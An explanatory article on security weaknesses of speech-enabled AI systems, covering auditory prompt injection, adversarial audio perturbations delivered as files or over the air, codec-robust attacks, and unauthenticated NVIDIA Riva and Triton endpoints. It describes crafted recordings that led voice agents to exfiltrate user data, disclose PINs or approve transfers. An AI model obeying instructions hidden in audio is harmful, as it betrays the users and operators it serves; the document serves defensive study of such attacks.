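# Unsecured audio uploads and direct data channels in speech-enabled AI systems

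## How sound becomes model input

Speech-enabled AI systems feed recorded or live speech to a model. They include transcription services, voice agents that answer a company's phone, and bank logins that recognise a customer's voice. The sound often reaches the model over a network, as an uploaded file or a stream of data from a call. If the operator checks neither the sender nor the recording, an attacker can deliver a crafted recording without playing it aloud. The recording might contain an adversarial perturbation, a small, calculated change that alters what the model does with it. It might also hide instructions for the model in material that a user has asked the model to work on, which researchers call auditory prompt injection.

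An attacker's options depend on what happens to a recording between the sender and the model. Suppose a stranger leaves a one-minute voicemail at a company, and an employee saves it as a file, uploads it to the company's AI assistant and asks for a summary.

### From file to samples

The assistant's server receives the upload as a sequence of bytes at an endpoint, a network address where a program accepts requests, files or streams. OpenAI, for instance, accepts audio files of up to 25 MB for transcription, in formats including MP3, WAV and WebM.

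A speech model cannot use those bytes directly. Digital sound is a long list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. The sampling rate is the number of samples per second. A channel is one list of samples, so a stereo recording has two. These lists are large, so most sound travels in compressed form. A codec is a method for compressing and decompressing audio, and the decoder is the program that turns the compressed file back into samples. According to *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026), messaging apps re-encode voice notes in Opus, internet calls use Opus or the older telephone codec G.711, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3.

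The decoder runs before the model, on whatever the sender supplies. In vLLM, an open-source program for running models on a server, the audio loader takes in the file and returns an array of samples and a sampling rate. For the voicemail, that rate is probably 8,000 samples a second, the usual figure for telephone sound. Many speech models take 16,000, so the software resamples the audio by computing a new array at the higher rate, which cannot restore detail that the phone line lost.

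Next the software mixes the channels down to one. vLLM averages them by default, though an operator can have it keep only the first channel, add the channels together or take the largest value at each instant. If the right channel of a recording is an exact inverted copy of the left, the average is silence, but a person wearing headphones still hears speech. So what a human reviewer hears can differ from what the model receives, even when nobody has tampered with the server.

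Models also handle audio input differently. Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026) describe in *One Waveform, Two Stories* how they prepared audio for five models. MOSS-Audio and Audio Flamingo Next average the channels. Spatial-Omni needs four separate channels to locate a sound and accepts at most 20 seconds of audio at a time.

The finished list is far larger than the file it came from. One minute of single-channel sound at 16,000 samples a second, with 4 bytes for each sample, comes to

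16,000 × 60 × 4 = 3,840,000 bytes, or 3.84 MB.

The same voicemail took up 0.48 MB in G.711, which uses one byte for each of 8,000 samples a second. A voice note of the same length in Opus at 16 kilobits a second, the lowest rate Roh and colleagues give for real delivery channels, would take up 0.12 MB and expand to the same 3.84 MB in memory. A limit on upload size therefore only loosely limits the memory that uploads will need.

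vLLM can also split long recordings into pieces, cutting at the quietest moment near each planned break to avoid splitting a word. With a limit of 30 seconds per piece, a 65-second recording becomes three pieces.

### From samples to an answer

Designs differ in what happens next. In the older design, a transcription program turns the samples into text, and a text model works from the transcript. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends this chained design to builders who want to see or replace each stage. They can, for example, store the transcript and run policy checks on it before the text model responds. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this design adds delay and loses information. A transcript of the voicemail keeps the caller's words but omits the tone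 of voice and the traffic noise in the background.

The newer design gives the sound to an audio-language model, a language model that takes sound directly as input. The Qwen team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the steps for one such model. The software converts the samples into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch at each moment. It makes a new column every 10 milliseconds, with 128 pitch bands in each, so the one-minute voicemail yields about 6,000 columns. A neural network called an encoder then condenses these sixteenfold, to about 375 sets of numbers, and the model processes them in one sequence with the user's typed words. At that rate, ten hours of sound, roughly the most the model can take, fills about 225,000 of the 256,000 places in its input.

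That shared sequence is convenient for the user, but it makes the defender's job harder because there is no transcript to inspect unless the operator makes one separately, and the model has no hard division between the employee's request and the stranger's voice. Experiments by Wang and colleagues give some idea of how much spoken words can sway such a model, even without an attacker. They mixed recordings of everyday sounds with synthetic speech that described the sound correctly or wrongly, then asked five models which sound was present. Accuracy was 24.8 to 46.5 percentage points lower when the speech contradicted the sound than when it agreed.

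In the last stage, the model takes whatever actions it is allowed to take. Many assistants can call tools, which are programs that search the web, send an email or change a booking. In a chained system, the text model calls them. In OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for live voice conversation, the model that receives the audio can call them directly. In the company's newer GPT-Live, one model talks to the user and hands tool use to a separate back end, while the customer's application controls permissions. Tools can make otherwise harmless text dangerous. Roh and colleagues observe that a request to transfer funds is harmless as text but harmful once the agent that produces it is connected to a bank.

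### Four ways in

The employee's upload is the simplest route, and a transcription website works the same way: somebody picks a file and the browser sends it.

In a second route, the request contains only a web address, and the server fetches the recording from there. Chen and colleagues note that self-hosted assistants such as OpenClaw, which people run over WhatsApp or Slack, can fetch media this way from web pages and messages. Whoever controls the address can replace the recording after someone has listened to it and found nothing wrong. *Multimodal Inputs*, part of vLLM's manual, advises operators to list the domains from which the server may fetch media, because an address may otherwise direct it into the operator's internal network. NVIDIA's serving software, Dynamo, is stricter by default. According to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, it refuses addresses that lead to private networks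 unless an operator allows them, and it handles no media until someone switches the feature on. Even so, when Dynamo divides a model's work between two machines, the second machine loads the audio again, and the address could in principle return a different recording.

Live streams are the third route, used by meeting assistants such as Zoom AI Companion and by the voice agents that answer calls at banks. OpenAI's *Audio and voice* recommends WebRTC, a standard for live media, for sound from a browser; WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open, for sound sent between servers; and SIP, the protocol that sets up internet phone calls, for telephony. The system starts to respond to a live stream before the sender has finished, so nobody can examine a complete file first.

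Audio can also move between internal services through a direct channel, which carries it to a model or its software without passing through the public upload page. In voicemail-to-text, for example, the phone system stores a message and passes it to a transcription service. The channel may be a network port meant only for other machines, or a shared folder. vLLM can read recordings from a folder on its own server if the operator permits it, and the request then contains a file path instead of a web address. Security depends largely on the assumption that outsiders cannot reach the port or write to the folder.

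### Who is asking, and whose recording it is

Authentication and authorisation guard these routes. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides what an identified caller may do. The employee with the voicemail is correctly authenticated by logging in with a password, and correctly authorised because the company's settings allow staff to upload audio for summaries.

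When an employee logs in and uploads a voicemail from a stranger, the login doesn't identify the speaker or show whether somebody edited the message before the employee received it. That requires input authentication, which establishes where a piece of audio came from and that it has not changed since. A genuine, unaltered voicemail can still contain something hostile.

Security writers use "authentication" both for verifying identity and for verifying the source and integrity of information. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects more than twenty definitions. Most concern the identity of a user, process or device, but several also cover the source and integrity of information. One NIST publication notes the confusion and separates identity authentication from source authentication and integrity authentication. Input authentication means source and integrity authentication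 applied to sound. The distinction also matters for live connections. In the usual arrangement that OpenAI describes, the application's server creates a short-lived secret when a browser opens a voice session. The secret shows that the application approved the session, but it provides no evidence about where the sound in that session came from.

Somewhere along each route, a recording crosses a trust boundary, the point where the system starts treating it as trusted data. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes to be trustworthy on the other. The program should validate data before moving it across. A trust boundary violation, the weakness named in the entry's title, occurs when a program mixes the two kinds of data in one structure, because programmers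 then lose track of which parts have been validated.

This is easy to do by accident with audio. One of OpenAI's sample programs, which tidies up a transcript, joins the developer's instruction and the transcript into a single piece of text with a line break between them. That is fine for a developer's own dictation. If the transcript came from the voicemail, a stranger's words would sit directly under the company's instruction, and the model could tell them apart only by their wording. Checking the file's format at the upload page would not help, because the file is valid.

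### Three kinds of harm

A fix for one possible harm often does not address the others, so it helps to consider them separately. For example, a fully updated decoder will still correctly decode a recording that hijacks the model.

Some input can harm the software even if no audio reaches the model. A malformed file may crash the decoder or, if the decoder's flaw is serious enough, let the attacker run code on the server. Embeddings, the sets of numbers that an encoder would normally compute from the sound, can also cause crashes. vLLM can accept them directly from the sender, but its manual warns that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine and tells operators to enable the feature only for trusted users. Such a crash can cut off everyone who shares the server.

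Other recordings leave the software running normally but make the model produce output that is wrong or serves the attacker. Chen and colleagues altered recordings in ways that listeners would take for natural echo, and got voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to run sensitive searches, download files from a source the attacker controlled and email out a user's information. They needed access to a model's inner workings to compute the changes, which attackers can often get because many developers publish their models or closely related ones.

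The remaining harm is to the operator's finances and credentials, and it can occur even when the model answers every question correctly. Processing audio costs money, so anyone who can reach an open endpoint can run up the operator's bill, and quickly if the model accepts ten hours of audio in one request. If the operator rents its model from another company, its server also holds a secret key for the account, and a thief who copies the key can run up charges from anywhere. Accepting audio by web address can also expose credentials. Cloud networks often have internal addresses that issue temporary credentials to the machines inside them, and an attacker who can choose what a server fetches may be able to direct it to one of these instead of a recording.

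## Digital delivery compared with playing sound into a microphone

In digital delivery, an attacker sends a crafted recording to a company's assistant as data, in a file or a call stream, so it never passes through a loudspeaker, air or a microphone. In over-the-air delivery, the attacker plays the recording from a loudspeaker near the system's microphone. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* and conclude that adversarial perturbations often fail when played aloud.

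### What a file gives an attacker

An uncompressed file delivers an attacker's computed audio samples to the server unchanged. The server may then resample the audio or mix its channels, but these steps are fixed computations, so an attacker who knows or correctly guesses the software can run them and check the result before sending anything. An attacker who plays sound into a microphone in an unfamiliar room can't test the room's effect on the audio beforehand in the same way.

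Digital delivery also gives the attacker exact control over timing. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, built an attack that adds sound just after a user has finished speaking. To do this in a room, they needed a device that detected the end of the user's speech and triggered a smart speaker. The device lagged by 25 milliseconds on average, and they designed the recording to tolerate delays of up to 100 milliseconds. In a file, the attacker sets the gap between the user's speech and the added sound when saving it.

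Repeated attempts are also easier with digital delivery. Many models generate words partly at random, so a recording that fails once may succeed the next time. Chen, Song and colleagues computed recordings on one model, Qwen-Audio, and tried each of them ten times on another, Mini-Omni. Only 17.3% of the tries succeeded, but 57.5% of the recordings succeeded at least once. If every try had independently had a 17.3% chance of success, about 85% of the recordings would have succeeded at least once, so some recordings must have been much more reliable than others. An attacker can find the reliable ones through an upload form from another country, paying only for the requests, whereas each try with a loudspeaker requires a person or a compromised device within a few metres of the microphone.

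Kamel and colleagues point out that digital delivery exposes an attack to digital forensics, cryptographic authentication and the detection of unusual traffic. An operator can keep the uploaded file and a record of the account that sent it, whereas a sound played in a lobby may leave no trace.

Playing a recording aloud also changes it. The loudspeaker and microphone each respond more strongly to some pitches than others. Walls and furniture return echoes with different delays, which overlap the direct sound, and the microphone also picks up background noise. These changes hardly matter for ordinary speech, because people and models both cope well with a little echo, but they matter a great deal for a perturbation, which depends on thousands of small, exact numbers.

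### A perturbation as an optimisation problem

Let x be the original recording, a list of samples between −1 and 1. Let d be a list of changes of the same length, f the model, and y the output that the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then:

find d such that f(x + d) = y, with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

The number ε limits how much each sample can change, which keeps the altered recording sounding like the original. With ε = 0.01, no sample changes by more than 1% of the largest possible value.

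Two seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second means 32,000 changes to choose, far too many for trial and error. Attackers therefore replace the requirement that the output equal y with a score, called the loss, that is high when the model is unlikely to produce y. If they have the model itself, they can calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each sample would reduce it. They adjust all the samples slightly, reduce any change larger than ε to ε, and repeat. Each change is tiny, but they all push the model's output toward y, and together they can affect the output more than what a listener hears in the recording.

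Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, used a variant with no original recording. The whole sound is computed noise, and the limit applies to its loudness.

Over-the-air delivery makes the problem harder. The model no longer receives x + d but whatever the room makes of it, and the attacker rarely knows the room. The usual answer is to simulate many rooms and look for a single d that does well on average:

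minimise (1/M) × [loss in room 1 + loss in room 2 + … + loss in room M]

Each additional room in which an attack must work adds a constraint on the same small set of changes to the audio. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) simulated a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone in turn, generated more than 700 room layouts, and computed one attack against all of them.

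### How large the change is

Researchers usually report the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). The power of a sound is the average of its squared samples, and the ratio is

10 × log₁₀(power of the recording ÷ power of the change)

Suppose the recording has a power of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical sample size of about 0.1, and the change has a power of 0.00001. The recording then has 1,000 times the power of the change. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and multiplying by 10 gives a ratio of 30 dB. Because power is proportional to the square of the sample size, a typical sample of the change is about 0.003, roughly a thirtieth of the recording's. Each additional 10 dB reduces the change's relative power by another factor of ten, and at 0 dB the change and the recording have equal power.

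The limit ε sets a minimum for this ratio. If ε is 0.01 and every sample moves by the full amount, the change has a power of 0.0001. For the same recording, the ratio is then 20 dB, and any other permitted change gives a higher ratio.

A high ratio suggests that a change is hard to hear, but doesn't guarantee it. A faint hiss may be inaudible under a loud vowel but obvious in the pause that follows. Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose hijacking recordings resembled natural echo, therefore reported a second measure of distortion alongside the ratio.

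### What the attacker knows about the model

Calculating the gradient requires white-box access, which means the attacker has the model's design and its parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone has this access to a published model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Kamel and colleagues add a grey-box case for services that also return confidence scores, which help an attacker tell whether a failed attempt came close.

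Attackers without white-box access often compute the recording on a public model, called a surrogate, and hope it transfers to the target. Small perturbations often transfer poorly because they exploit quirks of the surrogate. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) attacked systems related to CLAP, a family of public models that match sounds to written descriptions. They never queried the target systems while preparing the attack. One method added a small perturbation to an existing recording. The other generated a new sound of the same kind, such as a different cat's meow, choosing one that the public models misread.

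Of the models Torp and colleagues targeted, Audio Flamingo 2 was the least similar to those they had used, and its sound encoder shares no parameters with them. The perturbations overturned 18.3% of its correct answers on a standard collection of everyday sounds, while the newly generated sounds overturned 69.2%. The two methods produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer much less often, at 3.3% and 8.2% respectively. The tests used environmental sounds, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work on speech recognisers.

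### How the research developed

The systems attacked in the early work are long out of date. Roh and colleagues trace this work back to the mid-2010s, when researchers played distorted voice commands aloud to phone assistants. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner calculated small perturbations that made the speech recogniser DeepSpeech produce text of their choosing, but they delivered these as files. Other researchers soon adapted the idea to audio played aloud. One group hid commands in songs that same year, and in 2019 and 2020 two more accounted for room echo when optimising their perturbations.

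Researchers who study fake voices draw a similar distinction. In 2019, ASVspoof, a series of public contests in detecting fake speech, had separate tracks for logical access, in which synthetic or converted speech enters the system as data, and physical access, in which someone replays a recording to a microphone. Biometrics specialists now use the term "injection attack" for false data that enters a system without passing through the sensor.

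### The same attack by both routes

Chen, Song and colleagues measured how much playing an attack through the air reduces its success. Their test recordings followed a user's spoken question and were meant to make the model answer with a fixed refusal. The recordings succeeded nearly every time on eight models when delivered as data.

The team then moved to a room 10 metres long, with an air conditioner, a ticking clock and traffic outside. One loudspeaker played the user's question, another played the attack, and a phone one metre from each recorded both. Attack recordings optimised without simulated echo never worked on Qwen-Audio, even though the team had put no limit on the size of the perturbation. When the team included simulated echo, every attack recording worked at least once in ten tries with the loudspeakers on opposite sides of the phone, and 70% did with both on the same side.

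The success rate also fell with distance, averaging 78% across the eight models at one metre, 60% at two and 37% at three. This is roughly what one would expect, because in open space sound at three metres has a ninth of the power it has at one, while the background noise and much of the echo stay about as loud.

Sadasivan and colleagues found an equally sharp drop, but traced it to a different cause. They tried to make Qwen2-Audio, a public audio-language model, output one of three phrases, such as a request to delete the user's calendar events. As files, their noises succeeded in every setting, including the quietest and shortest. They then played the noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to the model, with these results:

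| What the optimisation allowed for | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts in time and background noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

The missing frequency bands accounted for the difference, which suggests that the uneven response of the loudspeaker and microphone was the main obstacle in this set-up. Each percentage comes from ten sampled outputs on a single model, so the jump from 0% is stronger evidence than the gap between 70% and 100%.

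In a follow-up test, the team further processed one of the successful noises, both as the original file and as the iPhone's recording of it. The file withstood the processing much better. Changing the sampling rate by a fifth in either direction left the file's success rate at 100% but cut the recording's to 0%. The strongest noise reduction left the file's rate at 70% and also cut the recording's to 0%. Playback had apparently removed most of the attack's tolerance for further changes, so mild processing was enough to stop it.

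Attacks with looser aims lose less of their effect when played through the air. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, aimed only to garble a transcript, so almost any wrong output would do. They altered a compact description of the speech, of the kind that other speech software computes, and used a second program to turn the result back into sound. After the audio was played indoors and re-recorded on smartphones, the recogniser got 78% of the words wrong, compared with 7% for clean speech treated the same way. This was a preliminary test with 100 utterances and the phone facing the loudspeaker. Torp and colleagues tested in worse conditions, recording with an iPhone on a noisy street in Hollywood. Against Audio Flamingo 2, their newly generated sounds produced the chosen wrong answer 18 to 19% of the time, and their perturbations did so between 1% and 12% of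 the time.

Attackers can also play spoken instructions over the user's own speech, without needing a delicate perturbation. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) reports that this could work at every distance tested, although the signal generally weakened as the loudspeaker moved farther away. Operators of voice agents in public places therefore still have reason to worry about loudspeakers. But if they test only with loudspeakers, they will underestimate what the same attacker could do through an upload form.

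### Compression as a defence

Digital delivery isn't always exact, because codecs such as MP3 and Opus save space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to hear. Attackers who want a change to go unnoticed tend to put it in that same detail, so compression may remove the attack too.

Early evidence suggested that processing a recording can help defend against adversarial noise. Roh and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which MP3 compression removed perturbations aimed at DeepSpeech, and WaveGuard, a 2021 system that processes a recording and flags it if the transcript changes. Sadasivan and colleagues tested EnCodec, a neural-network codec, against their own attack. It stopped the attack at every setting except the one with the least compression, where the original file still worked half the time. They warned that an attacker who expects a defence can prepare for it. Their own noises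 failed when shifted in time until they included such shifts in the optimisation.

Chen, Song and colleagues also tried MP3 and AAC, and their fixed-refusal attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the original recordings made the model misbehave without any perturbation, so the codec had nothing to remove.

CodecAttack, which Roh and colleagues published in May 2026, is a much better test. A neural codec turns sound into a compact set of numbers, called a latent representation, and later rebuilds the sound from them. The team altered EnCodec's latent representation of a recording, rather than altering the samples directly, and then used the codec to rebuild an ordinary audio file. During optimisation, they also passed the sound through Opus at different compression rates so that the result would not depend on any one rate.

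They tested the method in three scenarios. In the first, a caller makes a routine request to a bank's voice agent, and the target output is a sentence such as one that discloses a PIN or approves a transfer. In the second, an unqualified candidate speaks to an interview-screening system, and the target output is a strong recommendation of the candidate. In the third, the input is music, and the goal is to make a classifier report that a track is made by humans or infringes no copyright. They tested three public audio-language models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact target text appeared in the output.

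On average, 85.5% of attempts succeeded after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. For comparison, the team altered samples directly, with the same preparation for Opus and the same signal-to-noise ratio, and never got above 26%. They ran that comparison only for the banking scenario on Qwen2-Audio, where the like-for-like figure for CodecAttack is 80 to 88%. The gap is still very large. The banking results also show how much depends on the codec and the model (success in per cent, with bitrates in kilobits a second):

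| Method and model | Opus, 16 | Opus, 64 | Opus, 128 | MP3, 128 | AAC, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodecAttack, Qwen2-Audio | 10 | 80 | 88 | 88 | 2 |
| CodecAttack, Qwen2.5-Omni | 36 | 76 | 82 | 82 | 66 |
| CodecAttack, Audio Flamingo 3 | 2 | 40 | 48 | 38 | 0 |
| Direct change to samples, Qwen2-Audio | 2 | 24 | 26 | 24 | 0 |

The attack worked almost as well through MP3 as through Opus, although the team had prepared it only for Opus. AAC stopped it on banking speech for two of the three models but offered less protection for music, where success at the same bitrate ranged from 65 to 89%. Compressing Opus to 16 kilobits a second also helped, but that is the lowest bitrate that real services use. Success through Opus at 128 kilobits a second fell to between 21 and 29% when the interviews were in Mandarin and the instructions to the model were in English.

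The results differ because the two methods spread their changes across frequencies in different proportions. Codecs use most of their bits for the lower frequencies, which matter most for speech. In CodecAttack, 88.4% of the change's energy lies below 4 kHz, compared with 70.1% when the team altered samples directly. This is largely due to how EnCodec rebuilds sound, since random changes to its latent representation also put more than 90% of their energy below 4 kHz. The optimisation then moved more of the energy below 400 Hz, where Opus and MP3 reproduce sound most accurately. Roh and colleagues also found that Opus does not treat the two kinds of change differently within the same frequency range.

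Still, the gap between 88% and 70% seems modest next to the gap between 88% and 26%, so placement may not fully explain the results. Preparation for compression also mattered. When the team left it out of an attack on the music classifier, success through Opus at 32 kilobits a second or less dropped to zero. So neither changing the latent representation nor preparing an ordinary perturbation for the codec was enough by itself.

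AAC's better record with speech fits the same account. AAC discards the most detail between about 1 and 2.5 kHz, where EnCodec's alterations tend to fall. Music has enough bass to protect more of these alterations at lower frequencies, but speech doesn't. Converting every upload to AAC would often be worthwhile against this version of the attack. However, the team prepared the attack only for Opus, and the experiments do not show how an attack prepared for AAC would fare.

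CodecAttack has two important limits. It needs white-box access to the target, and a recording computed for one of the three models did not work on the other two. The results therefore show a danger to operators who run published models, but are much weaker evidence about closed commercial services. The change to the recording is also audible. In the banking scenario the signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 dB, so the change had roughly a quarter of the recording's power. The words stayed intelligible, but a person would notice the poor quality. That might not matter on a phone line, where people expect bad sound and perhaps nobody is listening. However, the team did not test the telephone codec G.711, and traditional phone lines carry little below 300 Hz, so they might remove part of the change.

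Other attacks suggest that the weakness is not limited to one codec. Torp and colleagues reduced their newly generated sounds to 8,000 samples a second and then restored the original rate. About 74% still produced the chosen answer on one of the public models used to make them. Liao and colleagues put their recordings through WaveGuard's processing before transcription. This cut the word error rate for an older attack, which silences the recogniser, from 99.5% to 7.6%, barely worse than for clean speech. For their own attack, the rate fell only from 75% to 57%. People who transcribed the same altered recordings by ear got about 5% of the words wrong.

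## Speech services that accept requests from anyone

To deliver a crafted recording as data, an attacker needs a server that will accept it. Commercial speech services usually require an account, which costs money and leaves a record, but some companies run speech servers that accept requests from anyone. The best documented cases run NVIDIA Riva, a package for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis that companies install on their own or rented machines. In April 2025, Trend Micro's *NVIDIA Riva Vulnerabilities Leave AI-Powered Speech and Translation Services at Risk* described 54 internet addresses, across several cloud providers, where Riva was open to outsiders.

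### What the standard installation left open

NVIDIA's quick-start guide had the operator download the software and models with a key from NVIDIA, then run a start script. Riva then accepted requests on port 50051 over gRPC, a common protocol for calling functions in a program on another machine.

A computer usually has several network addresses. One of them, 127.0.0.1, works only for programs on the same machine. Another may belong to the company's private network, and a rented cloud machine often has a public address too. The quick-start setup configured Riva to listen on 0.0.0.0, which means all of the machine's addresses. Any computer that could reach the machine could reach Riva, unless a firewall blocked it.

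Often no firewall blocked outside requests. In SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Patches Vulnerabilities That Could Let Hackers Exploit AI Services*, Alfredo Oliveira, one of the Trend Micro researchers, explained that the default cloud installation also created a network rule opening the service to the whole internet. The service was exposed only if the server accepted connections on its public address and the network rule let outside traffic reach it.

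Riva also came with gRPC reflection switched on. Reflection gives any caller a list of the server's functions and the data each one expects. This is useful to developers for testing, but it also lets someone scanning the internet recognise an open port as a speech service and work out how to use it. Trend Micro did not treat reflection as a flaw in itself. Riva's protocol is well known from public code, and keeping it secret would be weak protection.

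### Encryption without a check on the client

Riva's configuration file had settings for certificates. An operator worried about this could have filled them in, which switched on TLS, the encryption that also protects websites, and could reasonably have concluded that the server was now secure.

In ordinary TLS, the server sends the client its certificate, a file that ties the server's name to a public key and carries the signature of an authority the client trusts. The client checks the name and the signature. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on a temporary key to encrypt everything that follows. This verifies the server's identity and prevents anyone along the way from reading or altering the audio, but it does not verify the client's identity.

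Trend Micro found that even with every certificate setting filled in, the Riva server required only an encrypted connection and accepted anyone who made one. A bank's website also encrypts the connection, but then asks for a password. Riva had no such second step, so it would process a stranger's recording.

Mutual TLS adds the missing check by requiring the client to present a certificate too. NVIDIA's current speech containers, which package a model with the software needed to run it, offer both kinds. NVIDIA's *Common Configuration for Speech NIM Containers* lists three settings:

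| Setting | Encrypts the traffic | Client can verify the server | Server verifies the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISABLED (the default) | No | No | No |
| TLS | Yes | Yes | No |
| MTLS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row describes what operators of the older Riva got when they supplied certificates.

### A second way in through Triton

Riva converts each request into a form that Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose model server, can process, and Triton runs the model. The two programs ran in the same container, and the quick-start configuration opened both Riva's and Triton's ports to the outside. Triton's ports 8000 and 8001 accepted requests to run models, and port 8002 provided performance statistics.

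Protecting only Riva's port was not enough, because Triton's ports also gave access to the model. If an operator had put a gateway that required a password in front of Riva's port, 50051, an outsider could still have sent a request in Triton's format to port 8000 or 8001. The model would have processed the audio as usual, and the request would not have appeared in the gateway's logs. The operator may not have known that this direct channel existed.

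Trend Micro warned that some advanced Triton settings could expose older, published flaws to anyone who could reach its ports. Security researchers have since had more reason to look for new flaws. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues note in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* that Triton was among the targets when the hacking contest Pwn2Own added an AI infrastructure category in 2025.

### The two flaws and the fix

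The findings led to two entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to manufacturers, published an advisory on each. CVE-2025-23242 covers Triton, and *NVIDIA Riva Triton Inference Server Missing Authentication Vulnerability* (2025) attributes it to a configuration that let callers use Triton's functions without authentication. CVE-2025-23243 covers Riva's gRPC API, and *NVIDIA Riva gRPC API Missing Authentication for Critical Function Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) places the flaw in the quick-start component.

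The researchers reported the front-door flaw on 5 November 2024 and the Triton flaw ten days later. NVIDIA published its advisory on 10 March 2025, and the Zero Day Initiative followed on 13 March. Both flaws affect Riva on Linux up to and including version 2.18.0, and NVIDIA names 2.19.0 as the fixed version.

NVIDIA scored the severity of the Triton flaw at 7.3 out of 10 and the front-door flaw at 6.5, which counts as medium. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the front-door flaw at 9.1, which counts as critical, according to the record reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Both organizations gave it 3.9 points for ease of attack, because an attacker needs only a network connection. The scores differ because NVIDIA rated the possible effects on data and availability as low, which adds 2.5 points before rounding up, while the US database rated both as high,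 which adds 5.2. A company that uses Riva to answer its phones would have good reason to use the higher score.

For the fix, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 2.19.0 list a new configuration parameter that enables mutual TLS. They mention neither a change to Triton's ports nor a new default of refusing unknown clients. An operator who upgraded without setting the parameter may therefore have gained little protection.

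NVIDIA has since moved data-centre customers from the older package to the speech containers, which in practice close one of the two gaps. According to NVIDIA's *Runtime Parameters for Speech NIM Containers*, operators should publish ports 9000 and 50051 and do not need to publish Triton's. The other gap remains unless the operator changes the default setting, which still provides neither encryption nor a check on the client. NVIDIA's ready-made command for starting one of its English speech recognisers publishes both ports and sets no TLS mode, so the operator's firewall determines whether strangers can reach the recogniser.

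### What an outsider gains

The most direct gain for an attacker is free computing. Trend Micro showed that the server did not check its clients. This means anyone who could connect could have speech transcribed, translated or synthesised at the operator's expense. SecurityWeek quotes Oliveira as saying that the licence and the hardware are both very expensive. Trend Micro did not report finding anyone who had used a server this way.

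Trend Micro also listed abuse of paid API keys. An operator needs a key from NVIDIA to obtain the models, so an outsider who uses the server benefits from the operator's paid access without stealing the key. The current containers receive the key as a setting when they start, and an outsider would probably need another flaw to read it. Trend Micro did not describe any theft of keys.

Denial of service is also an inference, but NVIDIA's notes make it plausible. Version 2.19.0 fixed two bugs that could crash speech recognition, one triggered by invalid request parameters and the other by a client opening a stream and sending no audio. The previous release had fixed a gradual memory leak that was most visible with long recordings. NVIDIA did not describe any of these as security problems, and among trusted clients they are mostly a nuisance, but on an open server a stranger could have triggered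 them on purpose. An outsider could also have exhausted capacity without any bug. In 2.19.0, the feature that labels who is speaking in a live stream handled at most eight requests at once, so one person with eight open streams could have kept everyone else from using it.

An outsider could also use an open endpoint to tune crafted audio. Trend Micro did not raise this possibility, but it follows from the attack research, because repeated attempts increase the chance that a recording works. On an open server, the attacker can adjust the recording after each failure and try again for free, without risking an account. NVIDIA's notes also mention confidence scores in the output of at least one Riva recogniser, which would give the attacker grey-box access.

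This advantage is limited. An open server returns each result to the attacker, so tuning a recording there harms nobody until the attacker plays or sends it to a system that matters, such as the same company's phone agent. Anyone with a key and suitable hardware can also download NVIDIA's standard models and study them privately, which is more useful than sending queries. Open access matters more if the company has trained its own model and that model isn't available elsewhere.

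### Whether Riva was ever meant to face the internet

One could object that none of this is a flaw in Riva. Many back-end programs have no login because their makers expect them to run on a private network. Exposing one to the public internet is the operator's mistake, and no manufacturer can fully prevent it. Oliveira himself told SecurityWeek that Riva should not be exposed to the internet, and Trend Micro acknowledged that many people might dispute whether these issues were a security problem.

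But according to Oliveira, the operators had followed the instructions, and the default cloud installation opened the service to everyone. The certificate settings weaken the objection further, because operators who filled them in had noticed the risk and tried to address it, and the software did not indicate that the attempt had failed.

A safer default does not always prevent exposure. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in authentication, but it listens only on 127.0.0.1 unless the user changes a setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, still found 175,108 Ollama hosts that anyone on the internet could reach. In every case, somebody had to change the default or forward traffic to the program. Presumably many of these people wanted to use their model from another device and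 chose the quickest way to do it.

So a safe default doesn't stop people from exposing a server that has no login. This partly supports the objection, since operators clearly do make this mistake by themselves, but it also supports building in authentication, which keeps working after the server is exposed. The numbers can't show how much Riva's defaults contributed, because Ollama is free, runs on ordinary home computers and surely has far more users than Riva.

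### How many servers are exposed

Trend Micro's count of 54 addresses seems to be the only published figure for exposed speech servers of this kind, and it is now more than a year and a half old. It is a minimum and covers only one product, NVIDIA's Riva. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows how many Riva installations there were, so the count doesn't show what share were open.

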